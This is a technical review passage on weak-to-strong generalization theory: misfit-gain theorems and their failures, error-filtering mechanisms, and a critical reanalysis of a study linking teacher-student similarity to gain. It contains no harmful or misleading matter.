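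The same paper tested the theorem on 100 artificial tasks, and the student beat the teacher by a margin almost exactly equal to the misfit. It then used each of eight small teachers to train a larger student to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Under the theorem, the student's error should be no higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. This limit ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, and the students' errors exceeded it by 0.04 to 0.17. Although the inequality failed, the relationship was still useful, because the teacher with the lowest limit produced the best student.

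One likely reason for the failure is that the student could not represent the truth exactly. A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding a term that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error any function in the student's class can achieve. It also adds terms for the limited number of training examples.

### Cross-entropy and classes that are not convex

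Language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes both squared error and the KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for the whole family. For a convex class that contains the truth, it gives the following result, averaged over inputs:

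$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,s) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$$

The order of the terms matters here. The result requires training that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, with the student first, whereas ordinary training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$.

Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 on every question. The teacher gives 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest. The student can't tell the two halves apart, so it has to give the same probability to all of them. In the table, each misfit uses the order that the training in that column minimises:

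| | Student first, as the theorem requires | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of "yes" | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Teacher's error | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Misfit | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| Teacher's error minus misfit | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Student's error | 0.007 | 0.026 |

Both students beat the teacher. With ordinary training, however, the student's error is above the supposed limit, so misfit overstates the improvement.

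Another obstacle is that the class of typical classifiers is not convex. Such a classifier turns a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not a curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the probabilities of $k$ classifiers, and proved that the inequality then holds up to an additional error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

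They tested this method with 100 classifiers on four language tasks, using GPT-2 as the teacher and larger versions of it as students. Larger students had more misfit and lower test loss, as the theory predicts, but the misfit was consistently larger than the margin. Students trained on true labels also had a considerable test loss, which shows that the true function lay outside the students' class. When they scored the models against the predictions of the best of these students instead of the true labels, the margin matched the misfit more closely. The theorem concerns only loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

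Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the class be convex and contain the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, and add an explicit remainder to the inequality. For squared error it is

$$\epsilon = 2\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s-f\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s-\bar g_s\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training runs and $\bar g_s$ is the average of all the teachers that could have led to the student $s$. Teachers trained on different samples make different random errors, which partly cancel in this average. If the student's predictions equal this average, the remainder is zero and the expected margin equals the expected misfit.

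The remainder is hard to evaluate because it contains the student's true error and depends on the average teacher, which normally cannot be calculated. If only one teacher is possible, that teacher is the average, and the remainder is twice the square root of the product of the student's error and the misfit. The inequality then guarantees an improvement only if the student's error is less than a quarter of the misfit.

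Xu and colleagues tested their theory by fully fine-tuning GPT-2 and Qwen models. Students trained on the averaged labels of several teachers had a lower loss than students of a single teacher, and the difference was smaller for larger students. These results fit the idea that a large student approaches the average teacher, but they are weak evidence for it because averaged labels are usually better than a single teacher's, however the student learns from them.

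The theory also motivated a reversed cross-entropy loss, which swaps the student's and teacher's probabilities. On one set of preference data, this loss raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher from 66.0 to 67.5 percent. Using it only where the teacher was unsure raised accuracy to 69.2 percent. On an easier set about harmless responses, using the reversed loss throughout lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 94.9 percent, and using it only where the teacher was unsure made almost no difference.

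### The same misfit with a gain or a loss

Misfit can also measure how much worse the student is than its teacher. In the artificial tasks from the paper that proved the original theorem, swapping the two models made the new teacher's labels almost perfect, and the student's misfit then equalled how much worse it did than the teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the larger network, which was supposed to be the stronger student, learned worse features than the smaller one.

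A short calculation shows why. Let $q = g - s$ be the part of the teacher's labels that the student doesn't absorb. For a flat class, $q$ is at right angles to everything the student can represent, and expanding the teacher's error gives

$$\text{margin over the teacher} = \|q\|^2 - 2\langle f, q\rangle$$

The first term is the misfit. The second is zero if the student can represent the truth, which gives the original theorem. If the teacher's labels are perfect, $q$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent. The second term is then twice the misfit, and the margin is minus the misfit.

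*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) uses an example with two possible worlds to show that unlabelled data can't distinguish these cases. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The teacher's label is $2u + z + v$, so the closest function the student can learn is $2u + z$. The unabsorbed part is $v$, and the misfit is 1.

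| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $\tfrac12 u + v$ | $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Margin over the teacher | −1 | +3 |

In world A, the teacher uses $v$ correctly, and the student does worse because it can't use $v$. In world B, the teacher has the sign of $v$ wrong, so the student benefits from leaving $v$ out. The inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical in the two worlds, so any method that uses only these must be wrong about the sign of the margin at least half the time in one of the worlds.

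The student is not a poor one. If it trained on true labels, its error would be 1 in both worlds, which is lower than the teacher's. Even so, that remaining error of 1 is enough to make the misfit uninformative. In general, if the best possible student has error $\varepsilon$, the formula above limits the margin to the range

$$\text{misfit} \;\pm\; 2\sqrt{\varepsilon \times \text{misfit}}$$

When both values are 1, the range is −1 to 3, so the two worlds are the extreme cases. Misfit guarantees an improvement only if it is more than four times the error the student would have after training on unlimited true labels.

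### Which errors reach the student

Li and Cai conclude that a teacher's value depends on the student. For a student with a flat class, the trained student's error is

$$\|s-f\|^2 = \varepsilon + \|Pe\|^2$$

where $e = g - f$ is the teacher's error as a function of the input, and $Pe$ is the part of it that the student can represent. The student inherits this part in full and filters out the rest. Two teachers can therefore be equally accurate, and even make errors with the same pattern of overlap, but produce students of very different quality.

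Suppose a second teacher labels each input $-2u + z - v$. In world A, its error is 11.25 and its student's error is 8.25, which is 3 lower. The first teacher's student has an error of 4.25, which is 1 higher than its own teacher's but still lower than the second student's. Choosing the teacher whose student improves on it the most would therefore produce the worse student.

Training on a mixture of the two teachers' labels gives the student a lower error than training on either teacher's labels alone. In world A, the best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, which lowers the student's error to 2. In world B, the best weights are reversed, and using world A's weights gives an error of 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds.

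True labels can resolve the uncertainty because the formula for the margin is missing only one number, $\langle f, q\rangle$, which is the average product of the truth and the unabsorbed part of the label. We can estimate it by multiplying the true label by $q$ on some inputs and averaging the results. In the example, the product of the true label and $v$ is 0.5 or 1.5 in world A and −0.5 or −1.5 in world B, so one accurate label is enough to tell the worlds apart.

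If the labels are noisy, the average needs more examples. The number grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the margin, so detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many labels. Someone with true labels could also score the teacher and the student on them. Li and Cai's estimate makes the same comparison, but calculates as much of it as possible from unlabelled data and uses the true labels only for the rest.

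Finding the best mixture of $m$ teachers takes at most $m-1$ such numbers, however large the student is. With $n$ true labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$. This extra error can be lower if the researchers know exactly how each teacher learned from the truth, because they can then infer part of the truth from the teachers' labels.

In simulations, the number of labels needed to get the sign of every margin right 90 percent of the time varied with how closely the decisions were related. When all the decisions depended on the same missing number, 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 decisions. When they depended on independent numbers, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

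All of these experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student diverge in practice. Among teachers they constructed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when errors were concentrated in some directions.

### What filters the errors?

When the student is restricted to a fixed flat class, the teacher's errors that it cannot represent are filtered out. Other theories attribute the filtering to other causes, for example differences between the models' features, limited training time or a shortage of labelled examples.

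**Different features.** Dong and colleagues analyse a teacher and a student that can both represent the task well. The teacher's errors come mainly from noise in the $n$ true labels it trained on. Suppose the teacher's features relevant to the task span $d_T$ dimensions and the student's span $d_S$, with an overlap of $d_\cap$. If the student trains on $N$ of the teacher's labels, the errors that come from noise are proportional to

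$$\text{teacher: } \frac{d_T}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \frac{d_\cap}{n} + \frac{d_S}{N}\cdot\frac{d_T - d_\cap}{n}$$

The student copies the teacher's noise in the dimensions they share. Noise in the teacher's other dimensions acts as random noise for the student and averages out over many examples. With $d_T = 100$, $d_S = 20$, $d_\cap = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the teacher's value is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.011. Doubling the overlap to $d_\cap = 20$ nearly doubles the student's value, to 0.021.

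Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of recognising a car's make from a photograph. A student that relies on the logo can learn from a teacher that relies on the car's shape, because the shapes that mislead the teacher have little to do with the logo. Blum and Mitchell's proof for co-training assumes the same kind of independence.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a different error, which is how far the teacher-trained student falls short of the same student trained on true labels. The shortfall comes from errors on the part of the task that the student's main features cover but the teacher's main features miss. The student could have learned this part from true labels, but the teacher's labels don't contain it.

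Differences between the teacher's and student's features can help or hurt the student. They can help when the teacher's errors are noise within its own features, because a student with different features is less likely to copy them. They can hurt when the errors come from features the teacher lacks, because the student can learn the same errors even though it has those features. Neither result implies that students always learn more from less similar teachers.

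Xue and colleagues turned the overlap into a measure that requires no labels for the task. In tests with 150 small networks and 52 language models, it correlated strongly with the students' results after training. This doesn't contradict Li and Cai's two worlds, because Xue and colleagues assume that the teacher learned from true labels in a known way, which rules out arbitrary teachers like the one in that example. A measure can also predict trends across many pairs of models without guaranteeing the result for any one pair.

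Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns some directions faster than others, so limited training leaves the slower ones less fully learned. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 0.01, and their true coefficients are 2 and 0. The teacher has the first coefficient right but gives the second a value of 10, so its error is 0.01 × 10² = 1.

Suppose a student starts with both coefficients at zero. Each training step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the teacher's first coefficient, but only a thousandth of the remaining distance to the second. After 5 steps, the student has learned too little, and its error is 1.39. After 20 steps, it has learned most of the first coefficient and almost none of the second, and its error is 0.06. By 1,000 steps the error has risen to 0.40, and with further training it approaches the teacher's error of 1.

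In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time. They use it to explain how a student learns from either a weaker or a stronger teacher. With a weaker teacher, the student filters out noise in the directions it learns slowly. With a stronger teacher, it can learn fine detail that it couldn't have distinguished from noise in the same amount of raw data.

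*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) extends the analysis to a student that learns its own features. In the paper's artificial data, each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. A dog's face might be an easy signal and its tail a hard one. The teacher can use only easy signals, so it is right half the time on examples that have only hard ones.

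The student improves by learning from the examples with both signals. The teacher uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student learns from them how the hard signal relates to the label. With plenty of data, the student's test error comes close to zero while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. In the researchers' experiments, training the student until it matched every label raised its test error back almost to the teacher's level, much like the decline in performance Burns and colleagues saw on preference data.

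With less data, the student fits the labels by memorising the noise in each example. Oh and colleagues prove that this can be harmless if there are enough examples for the student to learn the signals too. Below a certain amount of data, memorising the noise makes the student perform poorly. A student can therefore match every training label and still disagree with the teacher on new inputs, so misfit has to be measured on held-out data.

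Regularisation, which often penalises large coefficients, can also change which of the teacher's errors matter. Suppose the true coefficient is 4 and the penalty halves whatever the student learns. With true labels, the student would learn 2, a squared error of 4 if the feature has a variance of 1. A teacher that overestimates the coefficient as 6 also has an error of 4, but its student learns 3 and has an error of only 1. If the teacher underestimates it as 2, the student learns 1 and has an error of 9. Li and Cai's general formula has an additional term for such students because the teacher's errors can partly cancel the student's own.

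**Too few labels to copy the teacher.** In all the theories so far, the student differs from its teacher in its features, training time or regularisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) showed that none of these differences is necessary. Its teacher and student are linear models with the same $p$ features. Both are fitted without regularisation, using the smallest coefficients that match their labels exactly. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's labels on $m$ new inputs.

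If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every coefficient and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. If $m$ is smaller, the student keeps only part of the teacher's solution, and it keeps more of the coefficients for features that vary more. For example, if one of two features has ten times the standard deviation of the other, a student trained on a single label keeps on average 91 percent of the teacher's coefficient for the more variable feature and 9 percent for the other.

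This loss of information helps if the features that vary less contain more of the teacher's noise than of its useful signal. It can't help if all features vary equally, because the student then loses signal and noise in the same proportion. Zeinalpour and Najafi study features whose variances fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank. For large $p$ and $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher if $m$ is any fixed share of $p$ below 100 percent. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.4, $m$ must also exceed a critical share of $p$. With a small, fixed number of labels and little noise, the student usually does worse than its teacher.

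The misfit theorem would predict no improvement here, because the teacher lies within the student's class, so the smallest possible misfit is zero. The student improves only because it has too few labels to reach that minimum. In a second model, where the student has more features than the teacher, the scarcer of labels and features acts as the filter. When labels are scarcer, adding more eventually removes the advantage.

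### Which assumptions fail for fine-tuned language models?

The misfit theorem assumes that training finds the function with the smallest misfit in a convex class. Fully fine-tuning a language model changes all its layers, and the functions it can learn this way don't form a convex class. Training also usually stops before reaching the minimum. As the gradient-descent example shows, stopping early can increase misfit either by removing errors or by preventing the student from learning the task, so a larger misfit doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain.

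The assumption that the student can represent the truth is also doubtful. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's students still had considerable loss after training on true labels, although only their final layer was trained. Full fine-tuning should reduce this error, but nobody can measure how much remains on tasks that people can't label reliably, which are the tasks where weak-to-strong training would be most useful. Without an estimate of that error, misfit can't guarantee an improvement.

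Most of the other theories treat fine-tuning as learning a linear function of fixed features. Dong et al., Xue et al. and Wu et al. cite earlier evidence that this approximates how language models change during fine-tuning. However, Burns et al. found that fine-tuning on a weak teacher's labels made correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, which suggests that the features can change in important ways. Li and Cai's results also no longer hold exactly if developers adjust the training settings separately for each teacher, because the teachers then don't share a single linear learning rule.

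Random variation may also matter less in practice than in theory. Dong and colleagues assume that it causes most of the teacher's error, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned language models, it was much smaller than systematic error, which more labels do little to remove.

Most of these results also assume that the teacher and student train on the same kinds of input. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyses cases where the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data contain different shares of a minority group, such as photographs of cows in deserts when most show cows in pastures. The student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, if the share is the same in both datasets. Its margin over the teacher tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares, and it can fail to outperform the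 teacher even with unlimited labels.

These theorems treat a label as a number or a choice among fixed answers, but language models often learn from long written solutions. Yuan and colleagues' student model gained ten points from training on solutions that all ended in wrong answers. Misfit between the two models' final answers can't measure what the student learned from the steps in those solutions.

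## Does low similarity before training predict a larger gain?

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity before training predicts how much a student will gain, whereas the misfit theorems use disagreement after training. They reasoned that if students improve by learning the teacher's complementary knowledge, those whose mistakes overlap less with the teacher's should gain more. In their weak-to-strong experiments, similarity, measured by CAPA, had a correlation of −0.85 with gain. But most of the variation in similarity was between tasks, so the result is weak evidence about which teacher to choose for a given task.

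### The experiment

The four teachers were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2. The three students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each student learned from each teacher on 15 language tasks, which makes 12 pairs and 180 training runs. The tasks included answering science questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers reduced multiple-choice questions to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random.

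For each task, they took the following steps:

1. They split 10,000 training examples at random into two halves and fine-tuned the teacher on the true labels of the first half.
2. The teacher labelled the second half.
3. They trained a small output layer on the student so that it could answer the questions, which gave its starting accuracy.
4. They measured CAPA between the teacher and the starting student on 1,000 validation questions.
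5. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's labels for three passes, using Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.
6. They measured the student's gain on 5,000 test questions.

The averages over all 180 runs were:

| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75.1% | – |
| Teacher | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
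| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Either the true-label student or the teacher is right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

When the researchers averaged over the 12 pairs, the rows were in the same order on every task. For each pair, they plotted gain against similarity across the 15 tasks, and gain was larger on tasks where the two models were less similar. Error consistency showed this trend almost as clearly as CAPA, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence showed it with more noise.

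### How much does the accuracy gap explain?

A student can gain simply because its teacher is better at the task. The gain is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{teacher} - \text{student before}) + (\text{student after} - \text{teacher})$$

The first part is the accuracy gap, which averaged 4.1 points, and the second is the margin over the teacher, which averaged 3.3. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely similarity and gain are related after removing what the accuracy gap predicts about each. With $x$ for similarity, $y$ for gain and $z$ for the gap, it is

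$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The result was −0.35. Based on the squared correlations, similarity alone accounts for 72 percent of the variation in gain, but only 12 percent of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. For the correlation to fall this far, the gap must be closely related to both similarity and gain. If it were equally correlated with both, each correlation would be about 0.88 in absolute value.

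The partial correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain already controls for the gap between teacher and student, so subtracting the gap from the gain doesn't change it. The gain minus the gap is the student's margin over its teacher, so −0.35 is also the partial correlation between similarity and that margin. This relationship is more interesting because it concerns what the student gains beyond catching up.

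The 180 runs are weaker evidence for the partial correlation than 180 independent runs would be. Goel and colleagues report that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs on the same task, so the 12 runs on each task largely repeat one observation. If all 180 runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the partial correlation would be about −0.47 to −0.21. If each of the 15 tasks counted only once, it would be about −0.74 to 0.22, which includes zero. The true uncertainty is somewhere between the two. The raw correlation of −0.85 would still be clearly negative with only 15 observations.

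### Differences between tasks

A student that mostly guesses has low similarity to any teacher and much room to improve, which alone can produce a strong negative correlation between similarity and gain. Suppose that, in each of five tasks, the teacher and the trained student both have 85 percent accuracy, with an error consistency of 0.5. Before training, the student guesses on some share of the questions and answers the rest as it will after training. Training only replaces the guesses with answers the student could already have given, so it learns nothing from the teacher's complementary knowledge.

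| Share of questions not guessed | Starting accuracy | Error consistency with teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 78% | 0.34 | +7 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.17 | +17.5 |
| 20% | 57% | 0.06 | +28 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | +35 |

The correlation between similarity and gain in this invented example is −0.98, although all of the gain comes from elicitation.

Controlling for the accuracy gap would remove the correlation here, because the gap and the gain are equal. On real tasks they can differ. On one task a student might score 60 percent, its teacher 65 and the true-label student 80. On another the scores might be 90, 95 and 96. The gap is 5 points in both cases, but the first student has 20 points of room to improve and the second has 6. If similarity also tends to be lower on the harder task, this difference in room to improve could still produce some of the partial correlation.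 Controlling for the scores of the starting student and the true-label student would be a better test.

CAPA falls when models are unsure, even between a model and its own copy. Tasks on which both models are unsure will therefore tend to have low CAPA, even if neither model could learn anything from the other. This can't fully explain the trend, because error consistency doesn't depend on confidence and showed nearly the same trend.

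The starting score could also introduce error. If the small output layer trained badly on some task, the student would look less accurate and less similar to its teacher than it really is, and its later gain would look larger. The researchers measured similarity and gain on separate questions, but this doesn't prevent the error, because both measurements use the same output layer.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only a correlation. They write that testing for causation would require making a model less similar to another without harming its abilities, which is an unsolved problem. In their plain-language summary, they suggest that similar models gain less "perhaps because there is less complementary knowledge". They also note that the experiment covers only questions with fixed options, so the result may not apply to free text or to tasks where checking an answer is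 easier than producing one.

### The runs left out

The researchers also tried three other teachers at first: SmolLM-1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On some tasks, these teachers were less accurate than the students were before training, and the students' accuracy fell after training. The researchers removed all three teachers from the analysis, which left 180 runs. If each had taught all three students on all 15 tasks, this excluded 135 runs.

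Selecting runs partly by their results can distort a correlation. Including the excluded losses would weaken the relationship if they occurred at low similarity and strengthen it if they occurred at high similarity. Either way, the published result applies mainly to teachers that are already better at the task than their students.

This restriction matters because low similarity increases what a student can lose as well as what it can gain. At the average accuracies of 79.2 percent for the teacher and 75.1 percent for the student, an error consistency of 0.5 means that only the teacher is right on 10.9 percent of questions and only the student is right on 6.8 percent. At an error consistency of zero, these figures rise to 19.7 and 15.6 percent. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain 4.1 points in both cases. Lower similarity helps only if the student can accept the teacher's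 correct labels more often than its wrong ones.

The researchers also dropped HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60 percent, where random guessing would score 50. Two models that mostly guess have low similarity, but a teacher that mostly guesses can't teach much, so HellaSwag may have been an exception to the trend.

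Other experiments confirm that results can be poor on the remaining tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students trained with the confidence loss on GPT-2's labels had a PGR of 61.0 percent on SciQ (science questions) and 27.5 percent on CosmosQA (commonsense reading), but −10.8 percent on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, the PGR on BoolQ was 32.9 percent. Students with a negative PGR may still have improved on their own starting scores.

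PGR is positive whenever the student outperforms its teacher, even if training made the student worse. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 tasks where the models' scores weren't already nearly perfect. This is compatible with the losses Goel and colleagues found with similarly small teachers. For example, a student that starts at 80 percent, learns from a 65 percent teacher and ends at 72 percent has outperformed its teacher but lost 8 points.

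### Different teachers on the same task

The correlation across tasks doesn't show whether a less similar teacher would be better for a particular task and student, which is usually what someone choosing a teacher needs to know. The differences in CAPA between teachers on one task may also be too small to measure well. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone can move error consistency by about 0.06 in either direction.

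Xue and colleagues ran experiments closer to this choice, keeping the task and student fixed while changing the teacher. Because every copy of the student started from the same point, the teacher that produced the lowest final error also produced the largest gain. The label-free measure from their theory is

$$\|P_S\,(I - P_T)\|$$

The matrix $P_S$ keeps the part of a set of labels that the student's main features can express, and $P_T$ does the same for the teacher. The matrix $I - P_T$ keeps the part that the teacher's main features can't express. The norm is largest when there is a pattern in the labels that the student could learn well but the teacher can't express.

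| Task | Student | Number of teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Three physical properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 |
| Two kinds of moral judgement | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 |
| Science questions, product reviews and commonsense reading | Qwen-7B | 28 |

In all three sets of experiments, students did worse when this measure was higher. The third set is the most comparable to Goel and colleagues' work because it used fully fine-tuned language models and shared two of their tasks, SciQ and CosmosQA. Among the smaller language models, a larger teacher often didn't produce a better student, and the measure predicted results better than size did.

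These results count against a general rule that less similar teachers are better, but they don't directly contradict the CAPA result. The measure compares internal features instead of answers, and it works in only one direction, so a teacher can have many features that the student lacks without raising the measure. The teachers also varied in quality. For example, the 150 molecule models had between 1 and 50 passes of pretraining, and a model with little pretraining is likely to be inaccurate and have few useful features.

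Some theory does predict a larger gain when the models are less similar. Dong and colleagues predict that a student filters out more of the teacher's noise when the two models' features overlap less, and they cite the CAPA correlation as agreeing with this. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* also finds that the student's advantage grows as its features become less similar to the teacher's. When the teacher's and student's training data contain the same share of the minority group, part of this advantage comes from the student relying less on the irrelevant feature. But both analyses keep the task fixed and measure similarity by the models' features, whereas the CAPA correlation mostly compares tasks and measures similarity by the models' answers, so it is weak support for either theory.

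Both views are incomplete, because a student learns only those teacher errors it can represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error (5) and the same spread of error across directions, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

A more direct test of CAPA would use many teachers of nearly equal accuracy for the same student and task, and check whether the teachers least similar to the student produced the largest gains. It wouldn't require altering any model, but it would need enough questions to tell the teachers' CAPA values apart.

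### Elicitation or transfer?

To separate elicitation from transfer, Goel and colleagues compared the teacher with a copy of the student fine-tuned on the same true labels as the teacher. Differences between these two models should come from their earlier knowledge or from chance variation in training. The table shows how often the teacher-trained student answered correctly in each group of test questions.

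| Which model is right | Share of questions | Teacher-trained student right | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% | Elicitation, transfer or the true labels |
| Only the true-label student | 10.0% | 71.9% | Elicitation |
| Only the teacher | 2.9% | 42.2% | Transfer of complementary knowledge |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | Mostly random changes |

The elicitation group contains a far larger share of the questions than the transfer group, based on the average accuracies in the earlier table. Multiplying each group's share by its accuracy gives about 7.2 correct answers per 100 questions from the elicitation group and 1.2 from the transfer group. These figures are approximate because multiplying two averages doesn't generally give the average of the products.

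These are correct answers, not gains. The student may already have answered some questions in both groups correctly before training, so measuring how much it learned would require subtracting its starting accuracy in each group.

The questions have only two options, so when exactly one of the teacher and the true-label student is right, the trained student must agree with one or the other. It agreed with the teacher on 42.2 percent of the questions where only the teacher was right, and on 28.1 percent of those where only the true-label student was right. A student that couldn't distinguish the two groups of questions would agree with the teacher equally often in both, so the 14-point difference is better evidence of useful selection than the 42.2 percent alone.

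The researchers repeated the split on the examples used to train the student. The student was right on 59 percent of the questions in the transfer group and 56 percent in the elicitation group, so it sided with the teacher on 59 percent of questions when the teacher was right and 44 percent when the teacher was wrong, a difference of 15 points. On new questions, the student followed the teacher less often in both cases, but the difference was about the same. The researchers describe this as the student falling back on what it believed before training.

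The results for individual pairs show a similar trade-off. Phi-2 produced the highest transfer score (44.2 to 50.2 percent) and the lowest elicitation score with each of the three students. Its students mainly gave the same answers as Phi-2 more often, including when Phi-2 was wrong.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found both effects in models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in a particle accelerator. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, distillation moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, reducing the KL divergence by more than half on average. The student's improvement came from jets that the teacher classified correctly. On jets where the teacher did worse than a student trained without a teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

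The strongest evidence for transfer in the language experiment comes from the questions the true-label student got wrong. The teacher-trained student answered 42.2 percent of these correctly when the teacher was right, but only 12.2 percent when the teacher was also wrong. The teacher's labels probably explain some of this difference. But questions that a smaller model can answer are also likely to be easier, so a second true-label student might also get more of them right.

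### Is the combined score a ceiling?

Goel and colleagues propose the combined score of 89.2 percent as the ceiling for weak-to-strong training. This is 2.9 points above the ceiling Burns and colleagues had used, which was the score of the student trained on true labels.

To reach the higher figure, a student would need an oracle that always identifies whether the teacher or the true-label student is right. The two models disagree on 12.9 percent of questions, and the true-label student is right on 10.0 of those 12.9 percentage points. A student that copied the true-label student would score 86.3 percent. To do better, a student would have to identify the minority of disagreements in which the teacher is right without getting too many of the others wrong.

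Any model that makes different mistakes raises the combined score, even if it has no skill at the task. A teacher that chose its labels by coin flip would be right on half of the true-label student's errors, which would raise the combined score to 93.2 percent. That is four points higher than with the real teachers, although a student could learn nothing about the task from random labels.

Retraining the student would have a similar effect. If two classifiers have accuracy $a$ and differ on a share $d$ of two-option questions, each is right on half of the questions where they differ. Their combined score is therefore

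$$a + \frac{d}{2}$$

Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the other half of the true labels changed 10 to 11 percent of predictions. If two equally accurate copies of the student disagreed on 11 percent of predictions, their combined score would be 5.5 points higher than either copy's own score, while the teacher adds 2.9 points.

This check is rough because the researchers' figure for changed predictions covers both teachers and students, and the teachers may have changed more. But the teacher would add more than a copy only if retraining changed less than 5.8 percent of the student's predictions. The researchers attribute most of the correct answers in the group where both models were wrong to random changes, and much of the remaining improvement beyond elicitation to transfer. Random changes could also produce correct answers in the transfer group, so the split also needs the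 retrained-copy baseline, scored in all four groups.

A trained student could exceed the combined score, because it can be right where both of the other models are wrong. Here it was right on 12.2 percent of such questions, though much of that may be luck.

### When disagreement is useful

EleutherAI tested whether removing disagreement between the student and teacher would help. It trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to predict the teacher's labels, then dropped the labels that the classifiers most strongly contradicted, usually 10 percent of the data. The student did worse than with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though it should have improved if the dropped labels had mostly been the teacher's mistakes. Some of the labels that would have surprised the student may therefore have been useful. However, the classifiers were unreliable on many tasks, and filtering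 also left the student with less data.

In another test, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Results again varied greatly between datasets.

The value of disagreement can also change during training. In *I-SDPO* (2026), the teacher is a version of the student with access to extra information. The student first learns to match the teacher where this is easy and moves it towards better answers. The remaining disagreements more often involve difficult text, solutions that differ from the teacher's but are equally valid, or points where the teacher is confidently wrong. Reducing these disagreements can bring the student closer to the teacher without improving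 its results. Similarity measured once before training can't capture this change.

For language models that learn token by token, *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) measures the size of a disagreement separately from whether the student is likely to be able to learn from it. At each position, it adds up the probability that the teacher gives to the student's $K$ most probable tokens:

$$C = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{student's top } K} p_T(v)$$

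If $C$ is high, the teacher's most likely tokens are already plausible under the student's distribution, and training mainly has to change their order. If $C$ is low, the student would rarely produce those tokens. Two positions can have equally large disagreements but very different values of $C$.

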